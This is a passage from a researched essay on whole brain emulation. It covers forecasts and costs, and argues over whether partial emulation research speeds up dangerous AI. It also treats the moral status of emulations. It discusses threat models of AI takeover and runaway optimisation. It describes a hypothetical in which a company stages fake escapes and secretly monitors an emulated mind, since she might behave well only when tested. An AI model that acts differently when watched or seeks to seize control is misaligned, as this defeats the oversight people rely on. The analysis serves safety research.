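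Schons expects a good model of an animal with fewer than a million neurons within three to eight years. If that works, he guesses that a convincing mouse emulation would follow in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and a first human emulation by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these estimates optimistic and says the human one could easily be off by 20 to 50 years and by a factor of ten in cost.

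The price of scanning a human brain is just as uncertain. The 2026 essay puts it at around $100 billion with today's electron microscopes. Expansion microscopy might reduce it to about $4 billion, with 16,000 microscopes running for a year. This lower figure assumes that engineers can combine the speed of one existing system with the sharpness of another.

Sandberg's earlier model, from 2014, estimated a date by drawing random dates for computing, scanning and neuroscience. His median for the first availability of the technology is 2064, according to *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*, an explainer for general readers. This is later than Schons's optimistic guess but within his margin of error. It is too early to judge the date, but the model's bottlenecks can be compared with progress so far. In the model, computing power was most likely to arrive last with one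 of the two data sets, and neuroscience with the other. By 2026, there were enough chips to run at least hundreds of emulations, while scanning and learning rules were both far from ready. This makes computing power less likely to arrive last.

Surplus hardware would then be a real possibility, in spite of the high cost today. If the first emulation needs as many chips as the central estimate suggests, its price will depend heavily on when it arrives:

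| First emulation arrives | Cost per hour if prices halve every two years | Cost per hour if prices halve every three years |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | $1,250 | $4,000 |
| 2048 | $20 | $250 |
| 2064 | 8 cents | $6 |

The table supports Eckersley and Sandberg's view that emulation would arrive more gradually if it came sooner. It would be a costly experiment in 2036, but almost anyone could afford a copy in 2064. This assumes that chip prices fall steadily until then, which may well not happen.

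McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025), in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, surveyed 22 people who preserve the dead in the hope of reviving them. On average, respondents gave a 62% chance that emulation will ever be technically able to revive anyone preserved by 2025, and 14 of the 22 expected it to be the first method that works. McKenzie and colleagues admit that people in this field are probably more optimistic than other scientists. Even so, respondents left a 38% chance that emulation would never work for these people, though some of that doubt may concern how badly preservation damaged their brains.

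### If advanced AI comes first

The 2026 essay predicts that AI will be able to do most intellectual work within 20 years, and probably within five to ten. If that is right, emulation will almost certainly come later. Such an AI could help to develop emulation by designing experiments and checking maps, but it couldn't make neurons grow faster, and each batch takes one to three months to mature in a dish. The essay allows three to twelve months to work out the learning rules, two to four to test them on a mouse, and two to four to scan a person. These steps mostly have to happen in order, so it gives about six months as a very optimistic total and more than a year as more likely.

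Schons is much less confident that AI will speed things up, because the work involves dozens of steps that depend on each other and on skills that take years to learn in the lab. The essay agrees with him about today's AI and budgets. Its shorter timetable requires much more capable AI, at least $10 billion for equipment, and experiments that nearly always succeed. Mistakes in the learning rules would be especially easy to miss on this schedule if they took years to show.

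If emulations arrive a year or more after such an AI, several of the feared scenarios become much less plausible. A lone emulation couldn't outwit a world that already contained cleverer minds. Lenders wouldn't finance millions of copied lawyers if AI did legal work for a thousandth of the price. The danger of runaway optimisation would come mainly from the AI, and any unfamiliar minds that came to dominate would probably not be descended from a scanned person.

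The remaining dangers involve people who want a particular human mind, whatever it costs. A ruler might want to keep ruling as an emulation, with AI doing the work of his guards and officials. The AI might also compress emulations in ways human engineers would have missed, and the number of copies could then grow very quickly.

Emulation would also be less useful for safety. The author doubts that a copied person would be more trustworthy than a well-tested AI and thinks researchers can learn about human values more cheaply by talking to living people. The first argument depends on how well AI developers can test their systems, which is uncertain. The second seems stronger, at least until an emulation has shown that it can learn like a person for years.

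### What a long pause would change

The essay describes one situation in which emulations could matter a great deal for safety, a worldwide agreement to stop developing more advanced AI until emulations are ready. The author's personal guesses are a 10% chance that emulations would be useful in principle and, if they are, a 10% chance of such an agreement, which gives a 1% chance of both.

The pause would have to last until the emulation was finished. Suppose it has the same chance of collapsing each month and lasts a year on average. If building an emulation takes 12 months, there is only a 37% chance that the pause will last that long. Finishing in 12 months is possible only if the pause begins after AI can do most of the scientific work. If governments stopped AI development earlier, emulation would follow something like Schons's timetable, and the agreement would have to hold for decades.

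A pause of that length would bring back many of the dangers that AI removes by arriving early. Emulations might be the most capable minds in the world when they arrived, with no cheaper AI to compete with them for work. If the agreement restricted AI research but let chips keep improving, a late breakthrough in the learning rules could allow people to run millions of emulations on cheap hardware within months. Governments could reduce this danger by limiting chips as well, or by deciding in advance how many emulations anyone may run.

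They would also have to decide what emulated researchers were allowed to study. A thousand copies of a good AI researcher, running at five times human speed, could do 5,000 researcher-years of forbidden work in a year. The copies would need 20 million H100-class chips at the central estimate, and inspectors could hardly overlook a data centre of that size. If engineers had learned to compress emulations to 15 chips each, the group would need only 15,000 chips and would be much easier to hide.

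## Arguments from the research path: partial emulations and AI built from brain science

Research on brain emulation could cause a catastrophe even if nobody completes an emulation. To copy a person, scientists would have to work out much of how a brain learns and solves problems. AI developers could use those discoveries straight away, and their AI might become very powerful years before anyone emulated a person.

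In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom warned that a push for emulation might instead produce neuromorphic AI, which borrows parts of the brain's design without copying any particular person's brain, and that this kind of AI might be especially unsafe. Byrnes (2023), in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, writes that people worried about AI, himself included, have usually considered getting emulation before human-level AI desirable but unrealistic. One reason it seems unrealistic is that anyone trying to emulate a brain would necessarily learn a lot about brains along the way.

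A participant in a 2020 discussion on LessWrong argued, in reply to doubters, that AI developers would be unlikely to ignore brain-scan data until a whole human brain had been scanned. Scanning would start with insect-sized pieces of brain and take decades to reach a whole human brain, at enormous expense. In the meantime, developers could train networks to imitate the activity of many partly scanned brains, much as they already train them to imitate text. Another participant was less sure that scans alone would help, because evolution fitted the brain's layout to biological neurons, and that layout might be of little use to software with very different artificial neurons.

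### Why most of an emulation could be worse than none

A 2026 LessWrong essay argues that emulation research is harmful by default. Its author, who admits to being no expert in neuroscience, has little against a finished emulation but objects to everything that would have to happen first. The author thinks that superhuman AI, if built, would most likely kill everyone, and that a faithful copy of a person could make itself more intelligent and then prevent this.

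The argument starts from the fact that some parts of the brain are much harder to copy than others. Electrical signals that last milliseconds are easier to model than changes in gene activity that last hours. Surface regions are easier to record than deep ones, and common cell types are easier to study than rare ones. Scientists will therefore understand some parts well while others are still a mystery, possibly for decades.

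The next step is that the parts they understand will be useful. The author uses "partial emulation" for anything that captures some of what makes human brains powerful, even if it can't speak or think. An accurate model of how a single neuron changes over several days would qualify, because it might contain a learning rule that works better than those in current AI.

Other people would then use these parts. If one team can emulate a mouse's cortex, the outer layer of the brain, another can make the simulation many times larger and train it to do something profitable. According to the author, the company Flourish already has $500 million to look for the brain's "core algorithm", and the group Astera Neuro has a similar plan and similar funding.

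However, the safety benefit comes only when the emulation is complete. The table shows what the argument implies for projects that stop at different points.

| Where the project stops | What an AI developer could use | What safety gains |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate model of one neuron over several days | A learning rule | Very little |
| An emulated mouse cortex | A design to enlarge and train | Very little |
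| A human model that is accurate for 30 seconds | A system with some human abilities and no reliable human values | Perhaps a little |
| A faithful emulation of a person | The same discoveries, plus the emulation if someone steals it | Possibly a great deal |

The author thinks that solving between 5% and 95% of the problem would be quite bad, and that most projects that make progress will end up in that range. One reader thought even this view was too favourable to emulation, because enhanced emulations might use their power to mistreat everyone else. If so, there may be no large benefit at the end to make up for the earlier harm.

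A project might try to avoid the problem by keeping everything secret until it had a complete emulation. The author doubts that such a large and long project could do this. Staff would leave and take their knowledge with them, and even a rumour that a method worked would encourage others to look for it.

A project could also leave out the slow learning rules, which the author considers the most dangerous part. Zanichelli and colleagues define a minimal emulation as one that covers nearly all the neurons, follows an accurate connectome and works at the speed of neural signals. They don't require it to learn. But the author expects that an emulation that can't learn would be about as useful as existing language models.

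Another reader objected that AI companies have no trouble making their systems more capable, so a few ideas from neuroscience would hardly matter. The author replied that this objection undermines the reason for wanting emulations. People who hope an emulation will rescue the world from AI assume it will have some important ability that AI lacks. If so, that ability will first exist in software shortly before the project succeeds, and AI developers will be able to copy it.

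This is a good reply to anyone who wants emulations to outthink AI, but a weaker one to someone who wants them for another purpose, such as learning what people value. The reply also matters less as AI improves, because AI developers will have fewer human abilities left to copy.

### Human for thirty seconds

Measuring every process in a human brain may be impossible, so engineers will be tempted to fill the gaps with machine learning. They would use brain data to build the parts they understood, then let a computer adjust the rest until the whole model performed well. Modellers already do this with fly brains. Cowley and colleagues (2024) trained part of a model to match overall behaviour, and Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) trained another model to succeed at a task.

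The 2026 essay describes what could happen if engineers did this with a person. In this scenario, they have accurate equations for the brain's fast signals but don't know how its connections change over hours and days. They replace the missing learning rules with artificial ones and train the system until it learns about as well as a human. For the first 30 seconds, the system behaves just like the person, because the fast signals determine almost all of its behaviour and its connections have hardly changed. But a day contains 2,880 such periods, and in each one the system changes itself slightly in ways that no human brain would. It gradually becomes a capable mind that thinks in an unfamiliar way.

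This is worse than the small errors in copied learning rules that could make an emulation drift. Engineers copying a human rule can check their version against real neurons and correct it. In the essay's example, they have no human rule to check against, and they chose the artificial one because it performs well. Tests of usefulness are also much easier to write than tests of whether a mind would still be kind after ten years. More training would therefore tend to make the system more capable without making it more human.

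Such a system could lead to domination by unfamiliar minds. It would do well in an interview, and its employer might honestly describe it as a copied person. People might therefore give it jobs they would never give an ordinary AI, such as judging court cases or commanding police. Its thinking would become less human as it gained experience, so the longest-serving copies would think least like humans, and they would probably also have the most authority.

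Runaway optimisation is more likely if an AI developer is not trying to copy a person. Byrnes describes the cortex as one large and fairly uniform learning system. Human drives come mainly from what he calls the Steering Subsystem, a separate part of the brain with a few thousand small, very different groups of neurons. A company that copied only the cortex would have a system that could learn almost anything but had no hunger, loneliness or affection. The company would have to give it a goal, which might be to maximise sales.

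This system would resemble agent B, the single-minded optimiser, with a human ability to learn. The company would have left out the part of the brain containing most of the competing wants that might restrain a copied person, because it had no commercial reason to copy them.

### What a map of the brain would teach

Byrnes replied to the essay and agreed with its main point. He expects a project that aims for a true human emulation to do more harm than good, though he doesn't hold this view strongly when he knows nothing else about the project. He had already said in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* that he hoped scientists would work out the cortex later rather than sooner. He also takes brain-based AI seriously as a danger. The Future of Life Institute's interview *Brain-like AGI and why it’s Dangerous (with Steven Byrnes)* (2025) covers why brain-inspired approaches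 might be the most plausible route to human-level AI.

He disagrees with treating all research towards emulation alike. He is enthusiastic about connectomics, the mapping of connections between neurons, because he thinks it would reveal much more about human motives than about how to build AI.

His argument depends on how the two parts of the brain differ. The cortex repeats similar circuits over a large area, so scientists can learn about it from a small sample. They have published tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex and a detailed map of a piece of it. Byrnes doubts that mapping the rest would add much, since a map is only a snapshot. It might show what the animal knows, but language models already contain plenty of knowledge, and the dangerous discovery would be how a brain works out something new.

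The regions behind innate drives don't repeat in this way, so researchers can learn little about the rest from a small sample. Byrnes estimates that specialists carefully describe about ten neuron groups in these regions a year. At that rate, 3,000 groups would take 300 years. A complete map would help specialists choose which groups to study first, for example by showing which ones might be involved in compassion, but they would still have to do the experiments and interpret them with a good theory.

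If they succeeded, AI developers might learn how to build something like human compassion into an AI. Byrnes points out that nobody needs this knowledge to build a powerful AI, so companies won't necessarily discover it in time on their own. But if both safety and capability require some piece of knowledge, somebody will find it before powerful AI arrives anyway. He thinks safety researchers often make the mistake of publishing such knowledge early, which only brings powerful AI closer.

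He also thinks that copying a brain without understanding it is impractical. He says that even today's fastest computer couldn't run the 1972 video game Pong in real time by simulating every transistor in the original machine. Engineers would have to understand what the circuits were doing and write a simpler program. The comparison probably exaggerates the difficulty for brains, since emulation projects already plan to ignore most of what goes on inside a cell. But it helps explain why Byrnes isn't very worried that a map alone would lead to an emulation or a powerful AI.

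The essay says that connectomics might be helpful on balance, and its author agrees with Byrnes that a project limited to mapping wouldn't produce an emulation. But the author distrusts the kind of argument Byrnes is making. Many people have said that their work would speed up AI slightly and safety a great deal, and the author thinks they were usually wrong. Funders are like buyers at a used car lot who can't tell which car is sound, so they should go elsewhere even if one of the cars is good.

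Byrnes replied that a bad record is a reason to examine each proposal sceptically, but not to reject them all. The amount of AI acceleration he would accept is "high but not infinite". His position seems right for connectomics, because he can explain in detail why the map would help one kind of research more than another. A funder who lacks the knowledge to check those details would still have some reason to follow the author's rule.

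They also disagree about how much time is left before human-level AI. The author thinks it is more likely than not to be over 20 years away, and hopes that treaties and social pressure could delay it for much longer. If so, giving up two years of a long delay would be a large sacrifice for a small improvement in safety research. Byrnes thinks a long delay is extremely unlikely. He would start slow projects now, even though a basic map of the human brain might not be ready until 2040 or 2050, because somebody will eventually have to make powerful AI safe.

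One reviewer of *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* suggests that the research could also let an AI study an emulation to work out what humans value. However, this would require a nearly complete emulation, so it wouldn't avoid the dangerous middle stages.

Stopping the research would also give up benefits outside AI. In Scientific American, Baum sees a case for holding off on neuroscience and brain imaging until people know whether emulation is a good idea, but he notes that these fields have many other uses, most of them good.

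### How much faster would AI arrive?

djbinder's essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that spending $100 million on emulation research before human-level AI exists would make AI arrive about one day sooner.

The calculation assumes that neuroscience is responsible for about 3% of progress in AI, or 11 days' worth a year. The world spends $1 billion to $2 billion a year on the relevant kinds of neuroscience, and the calculation takes the $100 million to be about 7% of that. Seven per cent of 11 days is 0.8 days.

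| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI progress due to neuroscience | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| $100 million as a share of a year's relevant neuroscience | 5% | 7% | 10% |
| How much sooner AI arrives | 0.2 days | 0.8 days | 4 days |

The 3% comes mainly from history. Of 20 major advances in AI that djbinder lists, neuroscience contributed directly to only two, the idea of a neural network and the convolutional networks of 1989, which process images. Another five have a weak connection to it, and the other 13 have none. Neuroscience's contribution over the past five years looks negligible, and djbinder considers zero the single most likely figure for the future.

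This record is weaker evidence than it appears, because nobody has yet had a brain's full learning rules to give to AI developers. For this reason, the author who thinks the research is harmful expects little to have come from neuroscience so far. Emulation research also aims at the learning rules, so a dollar spent on it could matter more to AI than one spent on average neuroscience.

An average acceleration of one day can also come from a small chance of a very large effect. djbinder considers a case in which neuroscience has a 20% chance per decade, or 2% per year, of a discovery that brings AI forward by five years, and calls this generous. If $100 million buys 7% of a year's research, it has about a 1 in 700 chance of producing the discovery. The average acceleration is then less than three days, but the money would probably have no effect, with a small chance of bringing AI forward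 by five years.

Schons expects a human emulation to cost tens of billions of dollars, so $100 million wouldn't pay for one. If the effect grew in proportion to spending, $10 billion would bring AI forward by about 11 weeks at the central estimate. The effect might grow more slowly as researchers ran out of good experiments, or much faster if the extra money paid for the work that worked out the learning rules.

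Losing even one day of preparation could outweigh the research's benefit if that benefit is small. In the same essay, djbinder estimates that the $100 million would lower existential risk by about 3 in a million, mostly through the unlikely case in which governments pause AI and wait for emulations. Suppose that one more year to prepare for powerful AI would lower the risk by one percentage point. Losing 0.8 days would then raise it by about 22 in a million, about seven times the benefit. The two effects would be equal if an extra year lowered the risk by only about 0.14 percentage points. So djbinder's estimate of 0.8 days doesn't contradict the claim that emulation research is harmful on balance, although it suggests that a project of this size would cause very little harm.

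### Evidence that could settle the dispute

The most useful evidence would come from an emulated animal that could learn. If researchers published the learning rules of a fish or a mouse, and AI companies soon used them to build systems that need much less training data, that would strongly support the view that partial emulations are dangerous. If the companies tried the rules and found them no better than their existing methods, djbinder's low estimate would be much more convincing.

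How engineers get their models to work would also be informative. If an emulated mouse behaved like a mouse for months using only measured rules, there would be less reason to expect human emulations to become unfamiliar as they learned. If the emulated mouse worked only after heavy training on tasks, the 30-second human would be a realistic possibility.

A complete map of a mouse brain could test Byrnes's claim sooner, because the test wouldn't require a working emulation. He would be right if the map led researchers to cells involved in caring for other mice, and they confirmed the cells' role by experiment, while AI developers found nothing useful in the new data on the cortex. He would be wrong if AI developers learned a new method from the map before anyone learned much about motives.

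Some of these results would come too late to help funders, because nobody could take back a dangerous learning rule after publishing it. Funders could reduce that risk by paying first for maps of the regions behind innate drives and leaving the cortex for later. These maps would lack part of what an emulation needs, but Byrnes expects researchers to learn the most about human motives from those regions, and a company looking for a better learning method would have less use for the maps.

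## Moral comparison: how much would be lost in each outcome

A precaution against one outcome can make the other more likely, so choosing between precautions requires some idea of how bad each outcome would be. The world's computers might run a trillion emulations whose jokes, politics and ambitions no present human could follow, or they might only calculate digits of pi. Most people would prefer the first future, because somebody would be there to enjoy it. But this assumes that the emulations are conscious and don't spend their lives in misery.

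### Whether anyone would be conscious

Bostrom cares whether a mind is conscious, not what it is made of, and he thinks complexity alone doesn't make something morally important. Closing a multinational company isn't murder, and a surgeon who removes a damaged part of a patient's brain doesn't wrong that part. By this standard, a trillion emulations that conversed brilliantly but weren't conscious would be worth no more than the machines calculating pi.

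In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively say that sufficiently accurate emulations of human brains would be conscious, as part of their view that the right kind of computation can produce consciousness on any hardware. They also think that a good theory of consciousness should help explain why people talk about it. Whatever makes a woman say that her tooth hurts would make a faithful emulation of her say the same, so it would be odd if consciousness were part of the explanation in her case but not in the emulation's.

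Baum is more cautious. In Scientific American, he accepts that consciousness may come from interactions between parts of the brain, which an emulation would reproduce, but notes that the science is far from settled. He thinks the biggest risk of emulation is that unconscious programs might replace conscious people, and he considers even the chance of this a reason not to emulate anyone.

Talking to an emulation might not settle whether it is conscious. Sandberg suggests in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that we could ask one whether it feels conscious and whether it is in pain, and that its answers would start to give us relevant evidence. But a faithful emulation of a conscious person should say it feels conscious whether or not it is, because it reproduces what the person would say, so only a "no" would be surprising.

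We have more reason to doubt that emulations would be conscious if they were compressed to use less computing power. A small network trained to imitate someone might talk about toothache only because she did, without containing anything like the process in her brain that made her feel pain.

### Hanson's defence of emulation lives

Hanson thinks most emulations would be glad to exist. In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, he told Horgan that they would keep most human desires, even ones that no longer served a purpose. According to the web page for *The Age of Em*, being an emulation seems good to most of them.

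This is less reassuring if employers decide who gets copied. Suppose that 1 person in 1,000 would enjoy working almost without a break, and that employers copy only those people. Nearly every emulation might then say that its life was good, even though almost everyone else would hate to live that way. These emulations have good lives if a good life consists of getting what you want, but if it also requires love, play or curiosity, they could be satisfied and still be missing a great deal.

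Bostrom and Shulman think that creators should design minds that are likely to approve of having been created. But they would avoid creating a miserable mind even if it approved, because an engineer could build in the approval. Baum raises the possibility that emulations would have less positive emotions than ours because their hardware was different. That would be unlikely in an exact copy but could easily happen after a few edits.

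Hanson has less patience with people who are horrified by the replacement of humans as such. In a discussion on Econlib (2016), he answered that this horror makes sense only to those who share a "strange conviction" about which creatures matter. Another participant compared emulation to replacing everyone's arms and legs with better artificial ones. He thought replacing brain cells with silicon chips would be no worse if the chips did the same job, including producing experience. Baum, however, doubts that chips can produce experience.

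Caplan complains in Econlib (2016) that Hanson assumes emulations are just as human as we are, and that only about 2% of his book is about biological people. In *Choices*, a late chapter, Hanson asks whether the emulation era would be good or bad. He says that people who care mainly about the very distant future will judge it by its influence on later ages, a subject he leaves out. That influence matters most for existential risk, because a century of cheerful emulations would not make up for permanent ruin afterwards.

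### Descendants have always been strange

Hanson also defends descendants who have changed a great deal. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he says that future human-level AIs are literally our descendants, not competing aliens, and that fighting them for being strange would be an evolutionary mistake. He had already included emulations in this argument in *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”*. He wrote there that people fear descendants with greater abilities and different values, and that it hardly matters whether those descendants are machines or flesh. He added that parents have had this worry since ancient times and have tried to pass on their values, with modest success.

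Evolution is a poor moral guide, because it would also favour the joyless workers in Bostrom's scenario. The historical part of the argument is better. Hanson says emulations would be no stranger to us than we would be to our ancestors, and few of us think the world became worthless when people stopped living as our ancestors did.

But all those past changes happened to people with much the same brains. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz reports a conversation in which Hanson says that hardship pushed foragers to adopt farmers' values. As people became richer over the past few centuries, they partly went back to foragers' ways. They still accept hierarchy and obedience at work, but outside work they prefer travel, art and democracy. If Hanson is right, the older desires survived thousands of years of farming and returned when conditions allowed.

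In this history, when human values were disturbed, something in human nature slowly restored them. An engineer who edits an emulation can change the part of its nature that does this. If a lineage's owners remove its interest in art to save time, that interest won't return even if the lineage becomes rich.

One reader of *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”* objected that later generations have not typically had both the power and the desire to exterminate earlier ones. Our ancestors were also mostly dead before their descendants became very different from them. By contrast, emulations running at 100 times human speed could go through 10,000 subjective years in a century, about as long as people have farmed. Biological people who disliked the results would still be around, and might be in the emulations' way.

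Caplan thinks that Hanson exaggerates how much people have changed. If he is right, history contains only small changes, and we can learn even less from it about large ones. He also says on Econlib that he counts only biological humans as his descendants, whereas Hanson counts emulations, and no historical fact will resolve that disagreement.

In the conversation Lantz reports, another speaker worries about AIs that want only profit, and Hanson replies that people already want profit. But most people want money to spend on other things. A population that wanted only profit would have moved from value drift to runaway optimisation.

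Hanson's comparison works fairly well for early, unedited emulations, which might differ from us less than we differ from foragers. It gives very little reason for confidence about minds that engineers have edited for generations. Even if human values would have become terrible without any emulations, that wouldn't make a bad future acceptable, and it would be a reason to steer the future more carefully.

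### Futures worse than extinction

Some people fear emulation more than they fear a machine with no interest in them, because of the possibility of torture. The forum contributor of 2010 saw this possibility as emulation's one drawback. In another online debate, a participant said his main reason for not having his body preserved for future revival was that he might wake up in a personal hell.

Copying emulations and running them faster could greatly increase the suffering caused by a single act of cruelty. Bostrom and Shulman argue that running the same program twice produces twice as much experience, and that a faster program fits more experience into an hour. If they are right, someone who tortures an emulation for an hour at 1,000 times human speed inflicts about six weeks of pain, and doing the same to a million copies inflicts about 114,000 years. This could go undetected, because the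 victims can't be heard and leave no bodies.

Emulations could also suffer through neglect. Sandberg warns that faulty early scans could produce brain-damaged emulations, which their makers would have a duty to look after. Gizmodo adds, in its account of his argument, that a simulated world might be too boring for the mind inside it.

These problems would start with animals. Sandberg once realised, as he turned off his office computer, that he was deleting a neural network. He decided that it was simpler than the bacteria he was probably squashing as he walked, but that a complex enough network might deserve concern. *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) proposes judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones. BioEdge explains that this means treating an emulated mouse with the same respect as a laboratory mouse. If pinching a real mouse's tail is cruel, so is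 pinching a simulated mouse's tail. Experimenters could give emulated animals virtual painkillers or leave out the pain system.

However, runaway optimisation could also involve suffering. An optimiser might run simulated people because they were useful for its calculations, and its goal would give it no reason to avoid making them suffer. Participants in the same debate pointed out that an AI built to serve human values, but with a mistake in them, could be worse than one that had nothing to do with people, because it would know about minds and have goals that involved them. A world devoted to calculating pi would probably have no value, but other narrow goals could produce a world with negative value.

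### Making emulations safe without mistreating them

Attempts to prevent a catastrophe might cause some of the suffering. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a company building an emulation called Emma around 2080. Her makers combine brain scans from thousands of volunteers, so at first her mind is an incoherent average. After several million years of computation and adjustment, she can think clearly, and the safety tests begin.

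The company repeatedly tricks Emma into believing that she has escaped and offers her chances to copy herself or kill her enemies. If she makes the wrong choice, engineers erase her memory, adjust her brain and test her again. They put her through betrayal and bereavement to see whether her goals survive, and make her averse to thinking about her own values. This stage lasts about ten million subjective years, or just under two calendar years. Her copies then go through ten billion more subjective years before the company sells her to the public, with special editions for armies and totalitarian regimes.

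Bradley and Saad don't predict that this will happen. They use the story to identify ten ways in which a company could wrong an emulation while trying to make it safe. Most of them come from precautions that would look sensible to anyone afraid of a takeover:

| Precaution | Why a careful company might want it | What it does to Emma |
|---|---|---|
| Staging fake escapes | She might behave well only when she knows that someone is testing her | Deceives her and secretly watches her thoughts |
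| Locking her in and limiting her abilities | She can do less damage if her goals are bad | Imprisons an innocent person and stunts her development |
| Rewriting unwanted beliefs | She is less likely to turn against people later | Brainwashes her |
| Deleting versions that fail | No dangerous version remains | Kills someone who has attacked nobody |

The company can't easily call the deletions self-defence. Bradley and Saad compare them to assassinating innocent scientists because the scientists' skills might one day cause a disaster. If Emma is more dangerous than a scientist, the company made her that way.

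Giving Emma a pleasant life afterwards would not be enough either. Someone who punches a colleague still wrongs her, even if he once helped her get a large pay rise. And happiness for a later copy does nothing for the earlier ones that the company deleted. The company might say that a less scrupulous rival would otherwise get there first, but if every company reasons like this, each creates the race that the others use as an excuse.

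Consent is a more promising answer for some emulations than for Emma. She can't agree in advance to the process that creates her, and nobody can give informed consent while being systematically deceived. But a living volunteer could agree before her scan to let examiners deceive her emulation, much as people join psychology experiments without knowing what is being tested. Her emulation would remember agreeing, but it might still change its mind after a thousand years, and a decent project would have to let it stop. Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, like Emma, so this solution may come too late for them.

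Bostrom and Shulman suggest saving early minds so that society can compensate them once it is safe. A company could store a failed version of Emma instead of deleting her, then wake her when better police or safer computers made her harmless. Bradley and Saad ask what would guarantee that nobody eventually destroyed the stored copies. Storage does nothing about pain she has already felt, but it is far better than deletion. It also costs much less than running a mind.

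The problem remains even if we doubt that Emma matters morally. Bradley and Saad think it would be reasonable to give at least a 50% chance that she is conscious and has interests of her own, and unreasonable to give less than a 1% chance that her interests matter as much as a person's. Even at 1%, mistreating her for ten million years has the same expected harm as mistreating a person for 100,000 years. At the 2026 estimate of $8,000 for an hour of an emulation's thought, those ten million years would cost about $700 trillion, so tests on this scale would need far cheaper computers.

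Shulman's restarted guards raise the same problem. Keeping a million of them on duty around the clock in eight-hour shifts would require three million deletions a day, or more than a billion a year. This would be a strange but acceptable way to prevent value drift if each deletion is like losing an afternoon's memory, but if each is a death, it would kill more people every year than any war in history.

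Treating emulations well can improve safety, because they have less reason to gamble on seizing power when they are comfortable. Bradley and Saad also suggest slower and less intrusive measures, such as banning some designs, legally protecting minds that might matter morally, and taxing companies according to how badly they treat such minds. They would prefer a worldwide halt until people know how to avoid both dangers, though they admit this may be unrealistic.

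### Correcting a mistake later

A bad future is less bad if somebody can still change it. After value drift, emulations who missed what their society had given up might be able to learn from saved copies of earlier minds. Even human extinction might be reversible. The reader who compared emulation to artificial limbs thought a society able to scan brains could easily make synthetic sperm and egg cells, assemble a human genome and bring people back.

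But somebody with resources to spare would have to want them back, which is unlikely after runaway optimisation. A drifted society could also lose interest in people or find our way of life unappealing.

Running fast would give emulations more opportunities to change course, for better or worse. If a society that normally had a revolution every 50 years ran 1,000 times faster, it would have one every 18 days. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that people could survive a normal lifespan among digital minds only if those minds established an extremely stable peace. Such a peace would protect a good society, but it could also prevent a revolution that might have ended a cruel one.

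### An illustration of the expected loss

Suppose a very good future has a value of 1 and an empty universe has a value of 0. These values are invented, and no one knows how to measure the real ones, but they help show how moral judgements and probabilities combine. The expected loss from an outcome is its probability multiplied by the size of the loss. If runaway optimisation leaves nothing of value, the loss is 1. If domination by unfamiliar minds leaves half the value, the loss is 0.5, so domination would have to be twice as likely as runaway optimisation to carry the same expected loss. If domination leads to so much suffering that the future has a value of −0.5, the loss is 1.5, and domination would only have to be two-thirds as likely.

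| Value of a future run by unfamiliar minds | Loss | Likelihood that gives the same expected loss as runaway optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 10 times as likely |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Twice as likely |
| 0 | 1 | Equally likely |
| −0.5 | 1.5 | Two-thirds as likely |
| −3 | 4 | A quarter as likely |

Someone who shares Hanson's view of descendants might choose the first row, or deny there is any loss. Someone who thinks the emulations would be unconscious, or that only recognisably human lives have value, would choose the third row. The two could agree completely about how the emulations behaved.

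The value of runaway optimisation can also vary, depending on the goal and on who is judging. Suppose the goal is to fill the universe with happy minds that all have the same experience. A person who cares only about total happiness might value this at 0.9. Runaway optimisation would then have to be five times as likely as a drifted future worth 0.5 to carry the same expected loss. A person who also values variety, friendship and discovery might value the same universe at almost nothing.

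Small chances of extreme suffering can matter more than any of this. Suppose a drifted future has a 95% chance of being worth 0.5 and a 5% chance of being worth −10 because its rulers keep vast numbers of emulations in torment. Its average value is then slightly below 0, which makes it about as bad as the universe of pi. This assumes that suffering can add up to ten times as much harm as a very good future contains good. People who doubt that suffering adds up across copies will give that outcome much less weight.

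If the assumption is right, protecting emulations from torture could do more good than trying to keep their values familiar. Laws that cut the chance of the terrible future from 5% to 1% would reduce the average loss by about two-fifths, even if they did nothing to stop the emulations' values from drifting.
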